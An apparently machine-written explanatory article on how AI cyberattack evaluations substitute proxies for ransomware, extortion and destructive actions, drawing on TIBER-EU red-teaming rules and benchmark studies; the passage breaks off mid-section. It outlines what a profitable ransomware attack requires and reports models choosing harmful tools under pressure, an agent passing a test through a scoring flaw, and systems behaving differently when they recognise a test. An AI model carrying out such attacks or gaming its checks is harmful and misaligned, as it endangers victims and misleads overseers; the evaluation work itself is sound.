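# Safe proxies for ransomware, extortion and destructive actions in AI capability tests

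## Why damage is tested through substitutes

AI developers, government institutes and university groups test how much of a cyberattack an AI system could carry out. They can stage most of an attack fairly easily by building an isolated imitation of a company's network, connecting the AI system to it, and watching whether it can break in and move from machine to machine. But they cannot let it encrypt a hospital's records or shut down a power station just to learn whether it can. Testers therefore score a *proxy*, a harmless or contained task that stands in for the harmful action, such as encrypting a folder of worthless files. Whether an AI system that passes could also do the real damage depends partly on what that damage requires.

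### The last stage of an intrusion

Security specialists call the damaging stage of an attack *actions on objectives*, a term from Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin's *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. This paper from the US defence company Lockheed Martin divides an intrusion into seven stages. In the first six, the attacker chooses a target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, gets it to run, installs a program that keeps access open, and takes control of that program from outside. In the seventh, actions on objectives, the attacker steals, encrypts or destroys data, or disrupts systems. Hutchins and colleagues were writing about espionage, so they treated data theft as the usual objective and damage to data or systems as a possible alternative. They also stressed that an attacker has to get through every stage, so blocking any one stops the attack. An AI system can therefore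 perform well on the first six stages without doing anything to the victim's data.

MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, groups the damaging ones under "Impact". They include encrypting or deleting data, wiping disks, stopping services, removing built-in recovery options, and extortion. These techniques differ considerably in what the attacker must achieve.

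*Ransomware* is malicious software that locks victims out of their devices and data, usually by encrypting the files, so that the attacker can demand money to restore access. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (2023), defines it in roughly this way. The attacker has to cause a loss that they can reverse and that, ideally for them, nobody else can.

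In *double extortion*, the attacker encrypts the victim's data but also steals it and threatens to publish it. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) credits the Maze and LockBit groups with introducing the practice. It takes more work, because the attacker must find files whose publication would hurt the victim and get them out of the network, but it gives the attacker leverage even over a victim with perfect backups. Some groups now skip the encryption. According to the NCSC, criminals tend to encrypt the systems of logistics companies, which cannot work without their data, but prefer only to threaten a leak against healthcare services, where patient privacy matters most.

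A *wiper* permanently destroys data or makes machines unusable. It differs from ransomware in *recoverability*, meaning whether the attacker can restore the data after payment. Both can use encryption, and MITRE's entry on encrypting data covers attackers who sell the key as well as attackers who never kept one. The NCSC counts WannaCry and NotPetya as disruptive attacks disguised as ransomware, because no victim of either could buy a decryption key. *Destructive Malware Targeting Organizations in Ukraine* (2022), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the ransom note displayed by the WhisperGate malware of January 2022 as fake. Scrambled files and a ransom note are therefore poor evidence that anyone could have paid to get the files back.

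Disrupting physical equipment is harder still. The attacker has to change what turbines, pumps or boilers do through the computers that control them, and those computers can fail while the machinery keeps running. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson. The team's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) adds a second heat and power plant to the list of targets. The attackers wrecked equipment without stopping the process it controlled. Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland's energy infrastructure* says that many sites lost communications and remote control while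 electricity generation and heat supply continued.

### What a paying attack requires

For ransomware to earn money, the attacker has to do six things:

1. Reach data that the victim needs. Files that nobody would miss give no leverage.
2. Deny the victim access to that data, usually by encrypting it.
3. Defeat the backups. Most of the ransomware that criminals rent out can delete local backups, the NCSC notes.
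4. Keep the means of restoring the data, which in practice means holding the right key for each victim.
5. Make a credible demand. The victim has to believe both the threat and the promise. In the attack on Royal Mail, the British postal company, the extortionist argued that payment would spare the company a data-protection fine. The attack was already public, so a fine could have followed anyway.
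6. Collect the money, typically in cryptocurrency, and turn it into ordinary currency without leaving an easy trail.

A wiper needs no key, ransom demand or way of taking payment, but it still needs to reach data that matters. Its user also has good reason to defeat the backups, since a victim who can restore everything within days suffers only a brief disruption. The destruction must be thorough too. MITRE points out that ordinary deletion often removes only the pointer to a file, leaving contents that a forensic specialist can recover.

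Encryption software is one of the easier parts of a ransomware attack to obtain. The NCSC considers ransomware easy to code, and cites one seller who offered the source code of a known strain for as little as 2,000 US dollars. Criminals also divide the labour: brokers sell access to networks, other groups rent out the malware and the leak site, and exchanges with lax checks handle the proceeds. Even so, few victims pay. An AI system could help a criminal without meeting all six requirements, because the criminal can buy what is missing. But a system that encrypts a folder on request has demonstrated a capability that criminals could already buy. The prototype by Raz and colleagues is broader, with a language model directing the attack on an already infected machine, but it does not model infection, negotiation or payment.

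### Why the damage cannot be real

Some attacks on MITRE's list cause damage that is permanent unless the tester has prepared the equipment so that it can be undone. They include overwriting files so that forensic methods cannot recover them, and corrupting a device's firmware so that it no longer starts.

Damage can also spread beyond the original target. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense records in *T1486 Data Encrypted for Impact Mappings* that encrypting malware may copy itself between machines like a worm. Even malware that does not spread can cause harm far from the machine it infects. The NCSC doubts that criminal groups can spare hospitals and critical infrastructure, as some claim to, because modern supply chains are too complex for an attacker to know whom an attack will affect. A tester working on a live network would have the same problem. After the ransomware attack on Ireland's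 health service in May 2021, hospitals lost access to appointment data, and some surgeons went looking for patients who had already had their operations.

The law is another reason to use substitutes. In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to write and sell ransomware and a separate offence to attack someone with it. The attack offence depends on authorisation, so testers may damage machines they own or have the owner's permission to damage. A company could in principle give permission for its working systems, but its customers, whose data and services are at stake, would not have agreed.

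### Four kinds of proxy

The mildest substitute is a *marker*, a small agreed sign that proves access without doing damage. The tester might ask the AI system to leave a particular line of text on a server that only an administrator can change. Capture-the-flag exercises, a kind of security puzzle, work similarly, except that the player has to back up the claim of access by retrieving a hidden string. A marker shows only that the system reached a place from which it could have done harm. Wiping the server may take just a short further step, since an administrator can delete almost anything, but extortion would still require nearly all of its steps.

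A *canary file* is a worthless file that the tester plants to record whether anyone reads, changes or encrypts it. If the file is an invented payroll spreadsheet, the AI system may encrypt it exactly as a criminal would encrypt a real one, so the technical act is genuine. But the tester has already decided which file counts as valuable, and there is usually no backup to defeat and no payroll clerk who needs the file.

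With a *disposable target*, the damage is real. The AI system wipes a virtual machine (a computer imitated in software), or sometimes a physical one, and the tester then restores it from a saved copy. The test leaves out the organisation around the machine: its backups elsewhere, the staff who would notice the attack and stop it, and the hundreds of other computers an attacker would have to hit before anyone reacted.

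*Simulated impact* exists only in a model of the target. In a software imitation of a power plant, a turbine "stops" when its controller receives a certain instruction. The model's builders may have left out the manual controls, safety systems and operators found in real plants. A simulation that treated the loss of remote control as the loss of power would have wrongly scored the Polish attacks as a blackout.

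### What a score is evidence of

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe intelligence or extraversion directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to benchmarks, the standard tests by which researchers compare language models. The paper separates the phenomenon of interest from the task that represents it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim based on the result. For ransomware, the phenomenon might be the ability to carry out an attack that earns money, the task encrypting a planted folder, and the metric the share of files encrypted. That test may be good evidence that a system can write a working encryption program, but it is very weak evidence that the system could extort a company, because it leaves out the backups, the demand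 and the money. Specialists would say that it lacks *content validity*, meaning that the task does not represent all the important aspects of the phenomenon.

Tests in other fields also rely on substitutes. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. One of their examples is an exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Similarly, a test that uses a small, tidy folder with helpful file names may overstate an AI system's ability.

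A proxy can also understate a system's capability if the system fails because of a quirk in the test that a real attacker would never encounter. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

A score may also conflate two properties of the system, its capacity and its propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability, or *capacity*, as something at which a model would usually succeed if it tried. *Propensity* is its tendency to behave in a certain way. A model may know how to wipe a disk but decline to do it. It then scores zero on a wiping test, and the tester learns nothing about its capacity.

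*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests propensity alone. It gives models a task and two simulated tools that could each complete it, one safe and one harmful, and explicitly warns them against the harmful one. The safe tool then keeps returning errors while the test adds pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Because the harmful tool is simulated and easy to use, choosing it takes no hacking skill. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a propensity score of 79.0% under pressure, the worst among the models the paper singles out. The figure covers chemical, biological and self-copying scenarios as well as cyber ones, and it describes 2025 models in a test designed so that the safe tool never worked. It is evidence of what those models would choose under such conditions, but not of whether they could have broken into anything.

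Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think that simply asking a model what it would do is weaker still. The systems that could cause damage are language models inside a *scaffold*, the human-written program that gives a model its tools, instructions and order of work. Such a system takes in far more information than a questionnaire contains and can act on it, so its behaviour may differ from the model's answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence for this preliminary.

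Whether capability or propensity matters more depends on who decides to do the damage. If a criminal gives the order, the system's propensity is only whether it obeys. But an AI system might also choose a destructive step by itself while working on another task, and a test that orders it to encrypt a folder cannot show how likely that is.

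## How human security testers simulate ransomware and sabotage

Security specialists staged harmless versions of destructive attacks long before anyone tested AI systems this way. In a *red-team test*, hired specialists break into an organisation much as a real attacker would, stop before doing damage, and report how far they got. In *adversary emulation* and *breach simulation*, people or software replay the known steps of real attacks, including encryption, against expendable targets. Organisations use these exercises to learn about their own defences, whereas testers of AI systems use similar proxies to learn about the attacker, which is the AI system itself. A proxy that works well for testing defences can be nearly useless for this purpose.

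### Attacking a working bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks developed TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), a framework of detailed rules for red-team tests, which the ECB published in May 2018. Testers attack a bank's live production systems, the computers that are handling customers' money at the time. Only a small "control team" inside the bank knows about the test, because defenders who expected an attack would be more alert than usual.

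Authorities and banks could choose whether to use TIBER-EU, but since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required selected financial firms to undergo tests of this kind. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules. They apply to systemically important banks and to payment institutions that handle more than 150 billion euros a year, among others, unless the authority decides that a firm's risk does not justify a test. The Commission modelled the rules on TIBER-EU, and firms can use the current version, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), as a handbook. According to an ECB guide for banks (2025), only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, and they take precedence over the framework.

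The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers follow at least three scenarios, based on groups that plausibly threaten the firm. The ECB wants the scenarios together to cover loss of service, corruption of data and disclosure of secrets. A double-extortion attack threatens both service and secrecy, so it fits within such a test, at least up to the point where the damage would begin.

### What the testers may not do

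The European Commission bars testers from five activities:

- unauthorised destruction of equipment
- uncontrolled modification of information and computer systems
- intentionally compromising the continuity of critical or important functions
- unauthorised inclusion of systems outside the agreed scope
- unauthorised disclosure of the results.

A "critical or important function" is one whose disruption would seriously harm the firm's finances or services, such as payments between banks.

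On a plain reading, the qualifying words would allow the bank to authorise testers to destroy a spare server, or to let them alter some records under controlled conditions. But the rule about critical functions has no exception for consent, so the testers may not deliberately stop the bank's payments even if the bank wants them to.

The ECB says that contracts with the testers should also rule out blackmail and threatening or bribing employees, neither of which the binding regulation lists. This removes most of the extortion from a simulated ransomware attack, because the testers can show that they reached the customer database but cannot frighten a director into paying to get it back.

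If a simulated attack turns out to be riskier than the planners expected, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) advises them to stop testing the affected systems covertly and switch to "purple teaming", in which the testers and defenders work together openly. The guidance's principle is that testers "will never deliberately cause real harm".

Testers may still cause damage indirectly. The test is realistic because the defenders don't know about it, but this also means they may shut down important systems to contain the attack, or call the police. The ECB treats both as possible reasons to reveal the test. A shutdown that would be sensible during a real attack could do more damage than anything the testers had planned.

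### Flags in place of damage

The testers cannot stop the payments, so they and the bank need another way to agree that the attack would have worked. They use *flags*, which are objectives the bank sets for each system in scope. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) requires the bank to state which kind of harm each flag represents and what the testers will do to demonstrate it. The Dutch central bank (DNB)'s template, *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (2026), also calls the flags "crown jewels".

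One of the ECB's examples concerns SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. The testers reach the flag by showing that they could disrupt the bank's internal SWIFT systems and so delay or halt transactions. They might show that they control an account that could shut down the servers, without shutting them down. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Template* (2020), which the newer guidance has replaced, had a similar example in which the testers had to show that they could initiate an unauthorised credit transfer.

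A second example in the ECB guidance goes further, requiring the testers to demonstrate the theft of funds by changing the accounts that receive them. The example does not specify whether any money should move, so the bank and the testers would have to agree on that beforehand.

A flag like the SWIFT one assumes that a tester who gained access could also have caused damage. The ECB's framework describes stages of an attack that closely resemble those of Hutchins and colleagues, but its last stage, "actions on target", covers gaining further access and reaching the agreed data, and leaves out destruction and disruption. This is reasonable for a bank, which mainly wants to know whether an intruder could get to its payment system. But such a flag, like a marker, leaves most of what extortion involves untested.

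An attack can also be harder in a test than in reality. mnemonic, a company that carries out these tests, says in *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* that its testers have four to six weeks per scenario, while an advanced attacker has six months to two years. It adds that a real attacker may accept detection in a ransomware scenario, whereas the testers must try not to reveal the test. A criminal who has started encrypting files may no longer need to hide.

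If the testers get stuck, the framework allows the control team to give them a *leg-up*, such as a password, a foothold in the network or information about a system, so that they can try the later stages. The control team should not give them the flag itself or switch off security controls, and the testers must record each leg-up. The test has no pass or fail result. The testers' final report lists the flags they reached and those they did not, as the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires.

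### Replaying encryption and destruction

TIBER testers describe their planned techniques in the vocabulary of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, as the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) recommends. Four techniques from its "Impact" category are especially relevant to ransomware and wipers. Testers can imitate each of them without harming anything valuable:

| ATT&CK technique | What a real attacker does | A harmless imitation |
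|---|---|---|
| Data Encrypted for Impact | Encrypts files or disks so that the victim cannot use them | Encrypt planted files |
| Data Destruction | Deletes or overwrites data so that the victim cannot recover it | Delete planted files, or wipe a disposable target |
| Inhibit System Recovery | Removes backups and built-in recovery features | Remove a backup made for the test |
| Service Stop | Shuts down programs that the victim relies on, or that prevent changes to their data | Stop a program that nobody needs |

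In adversary emulation, a team reproduces the methods of a particular group, usually in the order that group used them. Breach-simulation software automates much of this work, so a company can repeat the same attack every week. Libraries of small scripted tests, such as Atomic Red Team from the security company Red Canary, let a defender try one technique at a time.

To imitate ransomware, a simulation tool might encrypt a folder of planted "canary" files. The defender then checks whether the company's security software raised an alarm or intervened. Much of that software watches for suspicious behaviour, such as one program rewriting many files within seconds. It can detect this whatever the files contain, so planted files can work nearly as well as real ones.

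MITRE also uses emulation to evaluate commercial security products. In its 2022 round, it imitated Wizard Spider, a criminal group associated with the Ryuk ransomware, and Sandworm, the Russian military hacking group associated with NotPetya. The round therefore covered both encryption for ransom and encryption that only destroys. The 2024 round included behaviour modelled on the Cl0p and LockBit ransomware. MITRE's staff plan the attack in advance, run it against each product and publish what the product detected. They already know that the attack works, so they only need to find out how the product responds.

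### Testing a defence and testing an attacker

A technician who sprays a smoke alarm with artificial smoke learns whether the alarm works, but the test doesn't show whether the technician could start a fire. Likewise, if a script encrypts a hundred planted files and no alarm goes off, the company learns that its monitoring has a gap, but nothing about the skill of the employee who started the script. That employee may not even know how encryption works.

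The same holds when an AI system starts the script. If the tester supplies the encryption program, the location of the files and an account with permission to change them, the system has shown that it can follow an instruction. The test is informative about the attacker only to the extent that the system has to work out for itself which files matter, how to reach them, and what to do when the first approach fails. The tester should therefore report what the system had to discover as well as whether it encrypted the files.

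A proxy for testing a defence has to look like the real attack to the security software, while a proxy for testing an attacker has to be as difficult as the real attack. A proxy can meet one requirement without meeting the other. A folder of planted files on an open desktop may set off the same alarm as an attack on a hospital's records, even though finding the folder takes almost no skill. A puzzle that takes real hacking skill to solve might do nothing that security software would detect as ransomware.

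Red-team tests fall somewhere in between, because the testers must improvise and their skill affects the result. A bank can only learn about its defences if it already knows that the testers are good, since novices might fail to break into even a poorly defended bank. The European Commission therefore requires external testers to supply at least five references. Their team must include a manager with at least five years' relevant experience and two more testers with at least two years each.

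Someone testing an AI attacker has the opposite problem and needs to know how hard the target is to attack. Capturing every flag in a badly protected network is weak evidence of an AI system's ability. One sensible check is to have human specialists of known ability attempt the same task, and to record how many succeed and how long they take. Without such a comparison, a result like "the AI reached the payment server" is hard to interpret.

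Leg-ups also have a different effect in AI tests. A bank loses little by giving stuck testers a password, since it still learns how well its later defences hold. An AI capability test measures the attacker, so each leg-up leaves part of the attacker's ability untested. An AI system that took over a server after the tester gave it a password has shown only that it can handle the second half of the attack. Recording every leg-up, as TIBER does, is therefore even more important in AI tests, where a reader could otherwise mistake assisted success for a complete attack.

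Defenders could discover TIBER testers at any point, a risk that an AI system doesn't face in a test without defenders. When the test measures an AI system's performance as the attacker, the tester also has to consider whether the system recognises the exercise, because it might then behave differently than if it believed the target was real.

### Which safeguards carry over

Much of the older practice concerns safety and remains useful whichever side the tester is measuring. Under the DORA rules, the firm's management approves the scope and the supervising authority approves the plan before the attack starts. The testers report progress at least weekly. The head of the control team may suspend the test if it threatens data, equipment or services. The ECB also expects the firm to check before testing that it can restore the systems from backups, and it expects the testers to log everything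 they do.

After the test, the European Commission requires testers to remove backdoors and other malware, deactivate the channels through which they controlled machines, and securely delete information about the passwords they compromised. Its list also includes kill switches tied to the test's scope and end date. AI testers can adopt nearly all of this, and restoring a disposable target from a saved copy is usually far easier than cleaning a working bank's systems.

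Safeguards that depend on the human testers themselves transfer less well to AI tests. Human testers sign contracts, carry professional insurance and could lose their careers if they damage a client. They can also ask whether a server is in scope. An AI system has no contract or reputation to lose, and it may misread a boundary that a specialist would understand. Its tester therefore needs to enforce the important limits technically. For example, the safest way to keep the system away from machines outside the test is to run it on a network that cannot reach them.

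## Tests of single destructive actions

The simplest tests of an AI attacker isolate one harmful act, such as encrypting some files or taking down a website, and record whether the system succeeds. Because they test only one act, they take little effort to repeat. But the testers have to define success, and five studies from 2024 and 2025 did so in quite different ways. One relied on the attacking model's own report that it had succeeded. Others used a second model's judgment, a log of the system's actions, or a check of the target afterwards.

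Developers have long since replaced the models in these studies, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The scoring rules matter more, because a lax rule will also inflate the scores of new models.

### Scores that rely on a model's judgement

*AutoAttacker* (Xu, Stokes and colleagues, 2024) tested what language models could do after an attacker had broken into a network. The team, from the University of California, Irvine and Microsoft, built a small network of virtual machines without internet access and used it for 14 tasks. One was a ransomware attack, which the paper describes as encrypting the data files on the victim's machine. The target was disposable because the testers reset every machine before each task.

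OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded in all nine attempts at the ransomware task, three at each of three randomness settings. It needed 17 to 21 exchanges on average, depending on the setting. GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 never completed the task.

GPT-4 succeeded nine times out of nine, but the task was considerably easier than a real attack. Xu and colleagues had turned off the antivirus software, and for tasks that begin after a break-in they gave the system a working connection to the victim's machine. They also gave GPT-4 detailed instructions. When they replaced these with a brief outline, it failed all three attempts. It succeeded three times out of three, in only seven exchanges, when it could also draw on stored records of simpler tasks it had already completed, such as uploading a script and running it. Under the TIBER rules, the testers would have had to record much of this help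 as leg-ups.

A bigger problem is that the published workflow counts a run as a success when the model announces that it has finished. The researchers told the model to verify completion first, but they also found that GPT-3.5 could not determine whether a task was finished. A model could announce success even if its encryption program had skipped half the files. GPT-4 may well have encrypted the files every time, but its announcement is weak evidence that it did.

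*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a simulated ransomware operation in which two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model attacked a virtual Windows server with known vulnerabilities. The operation had four phases: exploring the network, finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them, and acting on the compromised machine. Meta used three other models to judge the results. Over 85 runs, the Llama models found open services and sometimes identified a weakness, but every attempt to exploit one failed. They never got far enough to encrypt anything, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether they could have done so.

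Even so, the judges credited the smaller model with more than half of the challenges that Meta classed as low in sophistication. Taken alone, that figure could make the model seem closer to carrying out a ransomware attack than it was. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of tests that use malicious coding requests, notes that Meta published no statistic on agreement between the judges. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the result depended on the choice of judges.

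The models' failure is also weaker evidence than it seems. Meta acknowledges that it used only simple prompting, and that a more skilled user might have got further with a better scaffold. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) raises the same limitation and notes that later work substantially surpassed the results of other tests with similarly minimal scaffolding. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found that matching the scaffold well to the model improved results by up to 2.6 times in contests where AI systems attack and defend simultaneously. GPT-4's perfect record and Llama 3's failure are therefore not directly comparable, because GPT-4 had a purpose-built scaffold and started inside the network, while Llama 3 had neither advantage.

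A judge can also assess malware without anyone using it against a target. One part of *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asked models for 160 pieces of malware, 20 of them ransomware. A GPT-4 judge rated whether each program contained all the requested components. The researchers also submitted the programs to VirusTotal, which checks files with commercial antivirus products.

GPT-4, in a scaffold that gave it the judge's score and let it revise its code, scored 66.9% with the judge but only 5.6% on the antivirus measure. Guo and colleagues conclude that there is a large gap between malware written by models and malware written by people. This is plausible, although antivirus products can also miss a new program that works. Neither number shows whether the ransomware would have encrypted a victim's files. The judge's scores may also have been too high. *RedCodeAgent* (2025), a later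 study that reused these requests, included a human check of programs that a judge had approved. Most were fairly complete, but others were unfinished or only outlines.

### Scores based on logged actions

A log can show what the system did without a model having to judge it. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and cybercrime. Varying the amount of detail and help in each task produced 440 versions. The team came mainly from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

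The AI system works with imitation tools that return answers but have no other effect, such as an email program that sends nothing. A grading program checks whether the system used the right tools with the right details, such as the correct card number when sending money. It gives partial credit and uses a judge model only for narrow questions, such as whether a phishing email is plausible.

The log shows that the system gave an order, but not whether the order would have worked. If a similar test had an imitation tool for encrypting files, the system could earn the points by calling it, even if it could not have written an encryption program or gained permission to change the files. Andriushchenko and colleagues call their tasks proxies for harm and accept that the imitation tools make them easier and less realistic. The grading program can also make the opposite error and miss a correct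 solution that uses an unexpected method.

### Refusals and failures

To keep propensity apart from capacity, Andriushchenko and colleagues report refusals separately. They also wrote a harmless version of each task, on a similar subject and with similar steps, which models almost never refused. These are some of their results for direct requests on the public test set:

| Model | Overall score on harmful tasks | Harmful tasks refused | Score on harmful tasks not refused | Score on harmless versions |
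|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 83.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% | 0.8% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 91.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% | 91.2% | 33.2% | 38.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a far lower overall score than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo because it refused most of the tasks. It did better on the ones it accepted. Llama 3.1 405B also refused most of the tasks, but it scored poorly even on the harmless versions. The test's required format for tool calls may be part of the reason, because the researchers noticed that Llama 3.1 models often struggled with it.

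The score on accepted tasks may be unreliable, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about 39 of the 264 public tasks, and these may have been unusually easy. On 132 other tasks, which the researchers kept private so that models could not learn them in advance, it scored 37.4% on those it accepted, compared with 91.0% on the public ones. The harmless versions are probably a better guide to capacity, because they also cover the tasks that the model refused in their harmful form.

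Separating refusals also changes a comparison in Guo and colleagues' malware test. Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 75.3% with the judge and never refused, while GPT-4 scored 66.9% and refused 11.3% of the requests. If each refusal counted as zero, GPT-4 scored about 75% on the requests it accepted, roughly the same as Mistral-7B.

The overall score is the relevant figure for deciding whether to release a model as it stands, since a refusal protects the victim. But a criminal may be using a model that rarely refuses, and the best evidence of what such a model could do is how well it does on the tasks it attempts.

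### Scores based on the state of the target

The larger part of the *RedCode* study tests whether AI systems will carry out risky operations on a computer. It contains 4,050 test cases in 25 scenarios, which include deleting important system files and shutting down running programs. The AI system works inside a container, an isolated software environment that the tester can delete afterwards. When the system has finished, a script checks whether the file still exists or the program is still running, then classifies the case as a refusal, a failed attempt or a success.

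Guo and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold through these tests and found high success rates overall. The systems refused dangerous operations on files and the operating system more often than they refused to run code that was merely faulty.

This is good evidence of what the systems were willing to do but weaker evidence of skill. In a third of the cases, the testers supplied code they had already tested successfully in the container, so the system only had to run it. In the rest, the system had to write the code from a summary or a step-by-step description. That takes some skill, but deleting a named file is one of the easiest things to program.

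*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) set a much harder task, because the AI system had to find a way into a web application before it could do any damage. The team, mostly from the University of Illinois, collected 40 publicly catalogued, critical-severity flaws in free web software and ran the vulnerable applications in containers. They also reproduced a working attack for each flaw, which typically took a person five to 24 hours, so they knew that every task was possible and that a failure reflected the AI system or its scaffold.

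An attack succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes. Two are directly destructive: making the website stop responding and modifying its database. The other six show that the attacker could read data, gain more control or misuse the server. A typical one is creating a file in a location ordinary users cannot access.

Three scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, attempted every application five times with a short description of the flaw and five times without one. The best result was 25% of the flaws with the description and 13% without it. These totals do not measure how often the systems could do damage, because reading a secret table counts as much as taking down the site. For one scaffold, reading the database made up 68% of the successes without a description and 30% of those with one.

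The checks for the two destructive outcomes are also lenient. In the paper's main example, a website built with the publishing software WordPress, the grader loads the front page to see whether the site still responds. A site that has crashed for a minute could fail this check just like one that is permanently ruined. To detect changes to the database, the grader compares one table's checksum, a short value calculated from the table's contents that should change if they do. The instructions ask the AI system to change as much data as possible, but editing one blog post earns the same credit as deleting them all.

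Zhu and colleagues did not include file deletion as a separate outcome, because deleting critical files often takes the site down anyway. But a website may keep running after an attacker deletes its old invoices and backups, and those could be the files that matter most to an extortionist.

Later auditors found faults in the original scoring. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which uses a corrected version of the benchmark, describes one in a task that required the AI system to make the website contact a particular server. The AI system could pass by contacting the server itself, without interacting with the website.

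### What each rule can mistake for success

Every scoring rule in these studies can give credit for something less than the harmful act:

| Scoring rule | Study | What it can mistake for success |
|---|---|---|
| The attacking model announces that it has finished | Xu and colleagues | A failed attempt that the model believes has worked |
| Judge models assess the attack or the code | *CYBERSECEVAL 3*; Guo and colleagues (writing malware) | A plausible account of an attack, or an unfinished program |
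| A program logs calls to imitation tools | Andriushchenko and colleagues | An order that would have failed on a real machine |
| A script checks whether a file or running program is still there | Guo and colleagues (risky operations) | A file that the system has moved, or deleted in a way that leaves it recoverable |
| A grader checks whether a website responds or its database has changed | Zhu and colleagues | A brief interruption or a trivial edit |

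Checking the state of the target is usually the most trustworthy of these, because an AI system can't pass just by sounding convincing. But the check may not show what caused the change. For example, a website might go down because its container ran out of memory, not because of the attack. Testers can guard against this by running the check on a target that nobody has attacked and making sure the result isn't a success.

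They can also combine rules. A script can check what happened to the files, and a person or a judge model can then read the record to see how the system did it. Anyone who read the record of a run that exploited the *CVE-Bench* fault would probably have noticed that the AI system had bypassed the website.

Even with better scoring, these tests would not closely resemble a real attack. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of AI systems as attackers, describes a persistent trade-off between rigour and realism. Single-action tests favour rigour because the tester knows exactly what the target looked like before and can identify exactly what changed. Newer tests give up some of that control and require the system to carry out many linked steps across an imitation network. According to *Autonomous Adversary*, researchers still know too little about how AI attackers perform against defences that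 respond to them.

### One run, two scores

Even a tester who checks the files directly has to decide what to count. Consider an invented example. A tester plants 20 canary files on a disposable machine and asks an AI system to hold them for ransom. The system encrypts some of the files, keeps a key, and stops. The tester compares each file with a saved original, then tries to restore the changed ones with the key:

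| Result | Number of files |
|---|---|
| Changed, and restorable with the key | 12 |
| Changed, but not restorable with the key | 6 |
| Unchanged | 2 |

The system changed 18 of the 20 files, so the run scores 90% if the tester is measuring damage. The same run scores 60% if the tester is measuring recoverable encryption, because only 12 of the files count.

The 90% score is the more relevant one for wipers, because an attacker who only wants to destroy data can discard the key and leave all 18 files unreadable. But that score assumes that the changes made the files unusable. A simple comparison with the originals would also count a file with one added comma.

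For ransomware, 60% is the more relevant figure. The six ruined files add to the victim's loss, but the attacker cannot restore them in return for payment. If a victim asks for proof that the key works and sends one of those six, they will have good reason not to pay. None of the five studies gives a score for restoring the files, although this would take little extra work. The tester only has to apply the key to copies of the encrypted files and compare the results with the originals.

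Both scores treat the 20 files as equally valuable. If the two files the system missed were the only ones the company needed, the attacker would have little leverage despite a damage score of 90%.

Neither score measures whether the system can defeat backups. An owner with copies of all 20 files on a disconnected drive could restore everything without paying and would suffer little more than a delay, while an owner without copies might have to choose between paying and losing 18 files. The system scores 90% and 60% in either case. To test the system against backups, the tester would have to include some, leave the system to find them, and check whether they survived.

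## The Ransomware 3.0 prototype

Each of the single-action tests left out most of a ransomware attack. Raz and colleagues at New York University (NYU) tried to combine the steps in one program, which they called Ransomware 3.0. It runs on an already infected computer and has a language model find the valuable files, attack them and write the ransom note. The team began work in late July 2025 and finished its evaluation by the end of August, according to Washington Square News (2025), NYU's student newspaper.

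One of the researchers, Meet Udeshi, told the newspaper that the prototype was the first "end-to-end" AI system to carry out a ransomware attack. That is partly right, because the model performed several linked steps without human guidance during the run. But the researchers had already made many of an attacker's decisions when they wrote the program, and some of the published scores are inconsistent with each other.

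### How the prototype works

Unlike ordinary ransomware, the NYU program contains written instructions rather than finished attack code. It sends these instructions to a language model on another computer, which replies with a short script, and the program runs that script on the victim's machine. The model then checks a log of what happened. If it judges that the script failed, it suggests a correction and writes a new version.

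The program, which is a scaffold, always takes the model through the same four phases:

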